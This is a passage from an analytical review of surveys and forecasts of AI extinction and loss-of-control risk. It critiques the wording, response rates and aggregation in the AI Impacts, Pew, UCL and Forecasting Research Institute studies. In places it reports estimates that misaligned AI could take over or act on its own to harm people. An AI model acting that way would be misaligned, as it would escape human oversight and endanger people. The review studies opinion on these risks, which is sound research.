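Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions but wanted a careful analysis of each risk rather than a poll about how much to worry.

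Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This explains why her team asked about extinction, but it does not answer the complaint that the wording pushes the numbers up.

The question about five outcomes tells respondents to assume that the machines will exist, which is the assumption Dietterich disliked. The extinction question does not, yet its mean was higher, so the assumption is not what makes the survey alarming. Respondents also seem to have felt free to reject an extreme, since about 36 per cent put zero on "extremely good", "extremely bad" or both.

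His argument that any answer can feed alarm is stronger. A probability cannot go below zero, so if the true chance of extinction is tiny, careless respondents can only err upwards. A few hundred careless answers will then raise the mean, with no errors in the other direction to offset them. The median is less affected by such answers, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the organisers asked about extinction without saying how it would happen or what the imagined AI could do. More detail would probably make the question clearer, but it might not lower the estimates, because the one version that names a cause, people's inability to control AI, had the highest median of the three.

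Other critics question the funding. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and sees AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The organisers publish the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers, so readers can check the questions for signs of a sponsor's influence.

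Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the list of venues leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She is right that this narrows the meaning of "AI researchers" in the headlines. People who publish at those conferences study harm to the public more closely than most authors at NeurIPS do, although that does not make them better judges of the risk of extinction. Mitchell had been invited to take the survey and had not replied. She said she generally ignores requests for work from strangers, and suspected that the survey therefore attracts junior people who get fewer emails. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers is consistent with her guess.

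### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely still has to enter a percentage. If she has never thought about the question before, she may enter 5 just to mean "small".

Ezra Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in 2023 that makes this a serious worry. They ran it on college graduates from the general public, as a side study to a forecasting tournament. In the usual format, people gave the chance of extinction as a percentage. In the second format, they first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, in the usual format and about 1 in 15 million in the second, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

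It is unlikely that either number was a settled opinion, since most of these people probably had no figure in mind and based their answers on how the question was presented. A percentage box suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100, and a list that includes death by lightning suggests odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it cannot show which of them caused the difference. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which it was. One of them proposed separating the two by giving some people rare events as percentages, and others everyday events, such as a coin toss, in the form "1 in 2".

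Grace and her colleagues discuss the result openly, and she gives several reasons to doubt that it applies to AI researchers. She argues that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not to 5. This is convincing for people who already have an estimate, but the experiment suggests that many people make one up when they see the question.

She also points out that many respondents answered 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and that it would be strange if they too had meant something minuscule. This is her best argument, because a person who writes 50 is plainly not trying to say "almost impossible". It is a stronger defence of the mean, which depends mostly on the high answers, than of the median, which depends on answers near 5 per cent.

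Her third reason is that people who have thought hard about the subject should have come across other rare risks by now, so if comparing risks lowered estimates, theirs should already be lower. Yet in 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 per cent on the extinction question, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues admit elsewhere in the paper that people may think about a danger because they already fear it, so this difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

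(They also cite a table that makes the difference look much larger. In it, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. The preprint's next table puts the median for both groups at 5 per cent on the same question. Both cannot be right, since a group in which 71 per cent answered above 10 must have a median above 10.)

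An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, was surprised by the size of the effect and expected it to be smaller among the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed views. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered AI researchers' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would drop from 5 per cent to 1 in 20,000, which would probably get little news coverage.

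Grace is right that one extreme result from a different population does not overturn the survey, and that nobody knows which format gives better estimates. But the objection stands until somebody tests it on AI researchers. That would take little extra work, because AI Impacts already gives random groups different versions of its questions, and adding one that asks for "1 in X" would largely settle the matter. Until then, comparisons between years are safer to rely on than the estimates themselves, because every year's respondents saw the same kind of answer box.

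### Which disaster respondents had in mind

The 2023 question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent who answered 5 per cent could have been thinking only of disempowerment. Newspapers reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

Grace concedes in a piece for AI Impacts that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Her team chose the broader wording to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. She sees some evidence that extinction's share is low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, so even the order of the words could matter.

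The broad wording is only partly a drawback for studying control, since a question about deaths alone would miss disempowerment. But the answers can't be separated afterwards into the two risks. A researcher who fears a virus designed with AI and one who fears that machines will gradually take over every important decision can both write 5 per cent, though a government would need quite different policies to reassure them.

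Surveys could distinguish the two outcomes by asking each respondent for separate probabilities of extinction and of disempowerment without extinction. Until they do, it is wrong to summarize these results as "extinction".

### Building AI and predicting it

Grace and colleagues write that experts have often made poor predictions about their own subjects, and that nothing suggests AI researchers are unusually good at forecasting. Their survey's results on dates give the clearest reason to doubt the respondents' forecasting skill.

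In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116. The first definition covers every task and the second every occupation, and both concern what is feasible, not what firms will adopt. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

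Several differences between the questions might explain the gap. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all labour, respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may remind them how hard some work is. Some may also picture physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right, but under any of them, respondents do not seem to base both answers on a stable date.

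A purely technical change to the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast was 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers from 2023. Among people who gave chances for fixed periods, those asked about machines that do every task gave a median of 50 per cent within 40 years, while those asked about machines that do every occupation gave only 10 per cent within 50 years, even though their period was ten years longer.

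Adamczewski then combined the two questions into one forecast. For each year he took the median of respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace's team had averaged them. His forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The same answers therefore put the 50 per cent date 26 years later than the well-known 2047. He is fairly confident that the questions should be combined but has very little confidence that the median is the better method, so 2073 should not simply replace 2047. He also found that people report the 2047 date far more often than the later one, which makes researchers as a group seem more certain than they are and seem to expect automation sooner than they do.

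Adamczewski's strongest recommendation is to show how far respondents disagree. For full automation by 2048, the middle half gave chances from 1 to 60 per cent. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, respondents split into two camps, one close to zero and the other close to certainty, and hardly anyone gives a figure near the average.

Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. But this works only when the errors differ from person to person. If a question's wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, surveying more people makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

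Some of the researchers' older forecasts can now be compared with events. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT and its successors were doing so by 2023. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, well above the best student. They were close on poker, expecting a program to be able to win the World Series in about 2020. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

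The researchers made the opposite error with robots. They expected one that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and nobody had shown one by then. Strictly, this does not count as a miss, because the organisers call a task feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year *if it chose to*, and a defender can always say that no laboratory had tried hard enough. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement noticed that events can prove such a forecast too late but never too early, so any scorecard will make the researchers look more cautious than they were.

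There has been less time to test the 2023 forecasts. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2045. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This makes 2045 look late, but it does not prove the forecast wrong, because Olympiad problems have known solutions and are far easier than research.

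The researchers' forecasting record covers what AI can do, so it doesn't show that those who underestimated AI's abilities also underestimated its danger. A person can be badly wrong about when a machine will prove theorems and still be right about whether people could switch it off.

Grace argues that the forecasts are worth publishing even if they are inaccurate. Honest answers from a fair number of researchers are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments are guessing about AI whether or not they admit it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Dietterich's alternative, paying people to study each risk carefully, would give governments more evidence, because respondents spend only about 16 minutes on the whole survey and nobody asks them to justify their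 numbers.

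## Surveys that ask for agreement or concern, and how experts compare with the public

Some researchers object to surveys that ask AI experts for percentages. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that questions like those of AI Impacts treat respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Other surveys ask people which statements they agree with, what worries them most or what they would like to happen. These questions are easier to answer, since most people know what worries them even if they have never put a number on it, but it is harder to tell what the answers show about control.

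### A disaster as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, a team led by Julian Michael asked researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with about 30 statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 36 per cent agreed it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems "could cause a catastrophe this century" at least as bad as "an all-out nuclear war". This figure includes people who agreed only weakly and excludes those who called the question ill-posed or did not want to judge.

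The 36 per cent is the share of researchers who called a catastrophe plausible. It doesn't measure how likely they thought one was, because people can call something plausible and still think it very unlikely. Michael and colleagues suggest that the figure understates serious concern, because some respondents found the comparison with nuclear war far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. The figure does understate concern about AI in general, but people who would accept only a milder statement were not saying that they feared mass death.

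Other respondents objected to the word "decisions", arguing that AI systems do not decide anything because every output comes from human choices about data, design and use. Leigh Estabrook had made a similar point about airline computers in 2006. A researcher who holds this view might reject the statement even if she fears the catastrophe. People can also agree with the statement without expecting machines to disobey, since it covers a missile-warning system that works as designed but mistakes a flock of birds for an attack.

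Michael's team wanted the views of people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 took part, or about 5 per cent. The team advertised mostly through mailing lists, flyers and Twitter, and wrote personally only to 568 senior authors, so this isn't quite a response rate. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. Fifty-eight per cent were in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main society, and researchers in Asia were badly underrepresented. Agreement with the catastrophe statement was higher among women (46 per cent) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53 per cent), so a different mix of respondents could have changed the overall level of agreement by several percentage points.

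The team also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their guesses were least accurate for the claim that larger versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average they expected 47 per cent to agree, and only 17 per cent did. They guessed much better on whether AGI should be a priority. Still, an error of 30 points is a good reason not to rely on one researcher's word about what "most of the field" believes.

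### What researchers write in a blank box

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let researchers describe their fears in their own words. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers in an online archive, and analysed 4,260 replies. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers to date, and it is larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

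Its response rate is much lower, though. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed replies from 4.3 per cent of those they invited, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts. Having more replies does not remove non-response bias.

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received written answers from 3,718 people. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent of answers mentioned existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative dangers.

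The 3 per cent figure for existential risk is low partly because of how the team divided up the answers. It separately counted worries that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control ("alignment and control", 4.0 per cent), too little human oversight of decisions (1.9) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.3 per cent, about the same as malicious use. The team did combine categories for how people use AI, and reported that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers therefore still mentioned these worries more than twice as often as losing control of AI, but the 3 per cent figure understates how often they mentioned loss of control.

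The same respondents could also tick possible harms on a list, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 per cent ticked misinformation. Fewer than 9 per cent named it in the blank box. Many researchers may likewise take existential risk seriously without ranking it first. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The blank-box question can't support that answer, because it shows only what people worry about most.

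The UCL result is still hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts percentages if they are taken at face value. In 2023 about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment, and people who believed they faced a risk that large would normally name it as their main worry. There are several possible explanations, and the UCL answers cannot settle which is right. The UCL survey covered a broader group, including scientists who merely use AI and social scientists who study it. People may also worry most about harms they can already see. Or many of those who enter 10 in a percentage box may not believe the figure in the way they would believe a medical diagnosis, as the experiment with odds of "1 in X" suggests.

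Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the team did not define AGI or specify a date. Few in either group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but those who agreed did so more often than those who disagreed (about 5 per cent against 1). Those who disagreed were far more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent against 2).

### Two smaller polls

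O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of AAAI, for which they give no response rate. Of these members, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence about their views on danger, since a member might expect new approaches to succeed where the current ones fail. Counting the 76 per cent as unworried would repeat Etzioni's mistake of 2016.

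AAAI members also had to choose between designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing AGI directly, and 77 per cent chose the former. Few people would probably argue for an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, so it is more surprising that 23 per cent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent said very plausible and 33 per cent somewhat plausible, while only 8 per cent ruled it out. The fullest account of the poll is *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech.

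As in Michael's survey, the wording makes it easy to agree. A risk is only a chance of harm, and respondents were judging whether such a risk was plausible, so many could agree and still be fairly optimistic. In fact, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, adds that more than four in ten saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the 41 per cent AI Impacts found in 2023 when it asked about the next 100 years, although the two surveys may have defined catastrophe differently.

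When Cybernews asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 per cent chose misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Only 4 per cent of the UCL respondents had written about alignment and control. Events between 2024 and 2026 may have alarmed researchers, but Cybernews also reminded respondents of misalignment by including it in a short list, whereas the UCL respondents wrote their own answers.

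A sample of 103 can't support much. If Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error on the two thirds (63.7 per cent) would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.637 \times 0.363}{103}} \approx 0.093$$

or about nine percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 54 to 73 per cent. The order of the main risks is shakier still. Misuse got 39 votes and structural effects 29, and if five people had switched from one to the other they would have tied. The lead of misuse over misalignment, 18 votes, is harder to put down to luck. Only 22 respondents came from North America, which gives a margin of about 21 points for anything said about researchers there.

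These margins cover only chance error. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy gives the number of people Cybernews invited, so readers cannot judge the response rate. The poll's timing was also unusual. Alliancy mentions the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who spoke of fears that humanity might disappear before the end of the decade, and researchers with strong feelings about that may have been especially keen to reply.

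### The same questions for experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked Americans and people who work on AI many of the same questions, so their answers can be compared without guessing at the effect of wording. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts.

Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. These included two of the main conferences on AI ethics, so Margaret Mitchell's complaint about the AI Impacts list does not apply here. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, the organisers emailed 7,933 people, which makes the response rate about 13 per cent. Among the public, 91 per cent of those asked took part, but they belonged to a standing panel that most people invited had declined to join or had left. Counting those people, the response rate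 is 3 per cent. Pew weights the public's answers to match the population. It can't do that for AI experts, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole group, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) includes two questions about control. People first said how much control they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". They then said whether they were comfortable with their control over how it is used or wanted more. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report the results on control in *Artificial intelligence in daily life*.

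| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives | 59% | 46% |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit | 14% | 23% |
| Want more control over how it is used | 55% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
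| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to benefit them more than harm them | 24% | 76% |

Nearly half of the experts Pew surveyed thought they had little or no say over AI in their own lives. The question was about personal say, so this result does not show that they expected humanity to lose control of AI.

Almost the same share of experts and adults want more control, but a quarter of the public was unsure, compared with 4 per cent of experts. Among people with an opinion, the public wanted more control by nearly three to one, and the experts by three to two. Among experts, 61 per cent of those at universities wanted more control, compared with 50 per cent of those in private companies. In September, Pew Research Center (2025) again reported that most American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

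The two groups agree on regulation. Most people in each worried that the government would do too little, and most had little confidence that it would regulate well, so many must want more regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well.

The experts are enthusiastic about AI but also see risks in it. Seventy per cent were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than among the public. They were much less worried than the public about jobs (25 per cent against 56). A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, helps to explain this pattern, though its response rate was 8 per cent. Forty-one per cent of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. UCL's own comparison with a British public survey found something similar. Researchers were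 far less likely than the public to think that the risks outweigh the benefits (9 per cent against 28), but both groups ranked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top harms.

### The public in late 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast.

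The 80 per cent figure measures how many Americans consider keeping control of AI important, not how many fear losing it. People can call something very important because they expect it to fail or because they take it for granted, as most would with safe drinking water. Respondents also didn't have to choose between goals. About as many wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers, and most thought economic growth highly important too. The result does show that hardly anyone in the United States is indifferent to who or what is in charge, and that most supporters of both parties care about it.

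A CBS News poll that month dealt more directly with the fear that machines will disobey. According to *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

The Russian pollster Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in an online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI "may get out of human control" were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that more than 60 per cent called them justified, but its breakdown of 18 per cent "definitely" and 41 per cent "rather" adds up to 59 per cent. Another 31 per cent thought the fears exaggerated, and 10 per cent could not say.

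This question is about whether a fear is reasonable, so a person could call it justified and still think the event unlikely, as with a house fire. Among Russians over 60, 68 per cent found the fear justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the American poll, however, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. The questions differ too much to show that the generations in the two countries really disagree, but the opposite age patterns are a reason not to explain such fears by age alone.

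### Wanting control, expecting to lose it and fearing catastrophe

Wanting control is a preference, expecting to lose it is a forecast, and fearing catastrophe combines a forecast with a judgement about how bad the result would be. A person's answer about one of these is not enough to work out their answers about the others.

People can want humans to control technology without expecting them to lose that control or fearing a catastrophe. A doctor may insist on being able to overrule diagnostic software, expect that she always will be able to, and foresee no catastrophe. Her patient may expect people to hand over nearly every decision to machines within 20 years, and look forward to it because he has found officials slow and unfair. An arms-control specialist may be confident that generals will keep firm control of military AI, and fear a catastrophe for that reason. Someone else may want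 control, expect to lose it and fear a catastrophe. Readers tend to assume this last combination from any one of its three answers.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them more than harm them, and 57 per cent wanted more control over it. These figures add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of the experts must have given both answers. An expert who wants more control is therefore not necessarily a pessimist, and may want to choose which parts of a useful technology to accept.

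Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. A pollster could truthfully record him as worried about work or as feeling powerless, but he did not predict that machines would escape everyone's control. He said he didn't know where the technology would end up.

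## Probability estimates from forecasters, risk panels and AI safety specialists

Groups other than published AI researchers have also given probabilities. In 2022 a group of people with excellent forecasting records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. In 2026 a group of people who work on threats to human survival put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. The second question covers more outcomes and does not mention AI, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

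### The tournament of 2022

The 0.38 per cent comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to compare 89 superforecasters with 80 domain experts. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions resolved within about a year. The experts worked on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and about 30 of them specialised in AI.

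The organisers hoped that people who disagreed would change each other's minds, so they took participants through four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared reasons and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's written arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts one last time.

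Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for accurate predictions. This is impractical for questions about 2100, because the results would come too late, and impossible for extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predict what other groups will forecast and earn more the closer they come. If the others are careful, the best way to predict their answer is to think hard about the question. However, this method rewards people for anticipating the views of careful people, who may all be wrong.

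Karger's team defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of all people, or about 800 million, within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
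| AI extinction | AI specialists (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was eight times as high. Experts and superforecasters were closer on catastrophe from any cause. The median across all the experts was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 9 per cent, a ratio of just over two.

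Estimates depend as much on how severe an outcome is being forecast, and over what period, as on which group is asked. The AI specialists' median is 12 per cent for a catastrophe by 2100, 3 per cent for extinction by 2100 and 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as AI specialists' estimate of the danger.

Like the 2008 Oxford poll, both definitions are imperfect measures of loss of control. They count deaths, so they leave out any future in which machines rule people without killing them.

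The superforecasters and the specialists had months to argue, and the organisers offered money for persuading others, but neither group moved the other much, even among the most active participants. The table shows the gap that remained after this discussion, so the gap can't come simply from superforecasters never having heard the case for worry, or from specialists never having met an informed sceptic.

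Forecasts also varied widely within the groups, which the medians do not show. For specialists and superforecasters combined, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. That range excludes seven people who answered exactly zero. A good forecaster generally should not give zero for something physically possible, though some may have rounded down a very small number.

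The experts had volunteered, and Karger's team warned that they did not represent their fields. One critic suggested that people who are open to unusual ideas are likelier both to sign up for such a tournament and to accept arguments about extinction. Another noticed that the background material on AI listed earlier estimates, beginning with one of 5 per cent. Participants with no firm view may have stayed close to the numbers they had just read. (The "1 in X" experiment on the public was a side study to this tournament.)

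Some skilled forecasters give high estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team known for its results in forecasting contests, gave a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before AI became capable of it. Their figure and the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent are for different events, because a takeover need not kill anyone. Samotsvety's question is much closer to loss of control than the superforecasters' question.

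### Who has been right about AI so far

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found that year that experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

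Both groups' forecasts were badly wrong, and the superforecasters' were worse. The superforecasters were also less accurate in predicting how AI systems would score on several standard tests, where progress was again faster than most people expected. Across all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no sign that more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction.

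The specialists have so far predicted AI progress somewhat better than the superforecasters, so the low estimates can't be defended on the grounds that superforecasters predict better in general. But as with the AI Impacts respondents, accuracy about what AI can do is weak evidence of accuracy about its dangers, so the specialists' estimate of 12 per cent is not necessarily closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent.

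### A continuing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes new forecasts every month or so, whereas a tournament captures opinion only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, whom the institute chose itself. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

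Most of the panel's early questions were about how fast AI would improve and spread. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a team member said the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, where it can include people who know the arguments closely, but promised some risk questions later. In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

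The organisers asked for separate answers depending on how quickly AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
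|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10 per cent is the most quotable of these figures, and it depends on an "if". Suppose an expert gives these answers and thinks the chance of rapid progress is one in four, with slow progress otherwise. Her overall estimate for 2100 is then

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\%$$

This simplifies things, since progress may well fall between the two scenarios, but it shows how much the condition matters.

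The panel seems less worried than the tournament's AI specialists. In 2022 those specialists gave 12 per cent for nearly the same event by 2100 with no condition attached, while the panel's median was only 10 per cent assuming rapid progress. The later figure is lower even though AI improved greatly between the two surveys. The most likely reason is that the institute picked its panel to cover the field, whereas the tournament's experts had volunteered to spend months forecasting risks to humanity's survival.

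According to the Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it gives governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the death toll would reach 800 million. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards first, as Sean Mead had hoped in 2006.

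The institute also calculated the share of the total risk of such a catastrophe that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was 67 per cent if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow. These shares come from each person's own pair of answers, unlike a share calculated from the AI Impacts medians. But "caused by AI" still includes both systems that act against human instructions and systems that carry out harmful ones.

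The groups disagree less when the threshold is lower. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the experts 62, while the public gave 35. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Either could cause people to lose control of a power grid for a day and then regain it.

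Superforecasters do not now expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts on a question based on the work of METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. The question was when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The answer will soon be known, and if the superforecasters turn out to be closer, the Olympiad result will look less like a lasting weakness in their judgement of AI.

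The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not resolve the question, because the models had already been released.

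### The MIT study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland compared loss of control with other dangers from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

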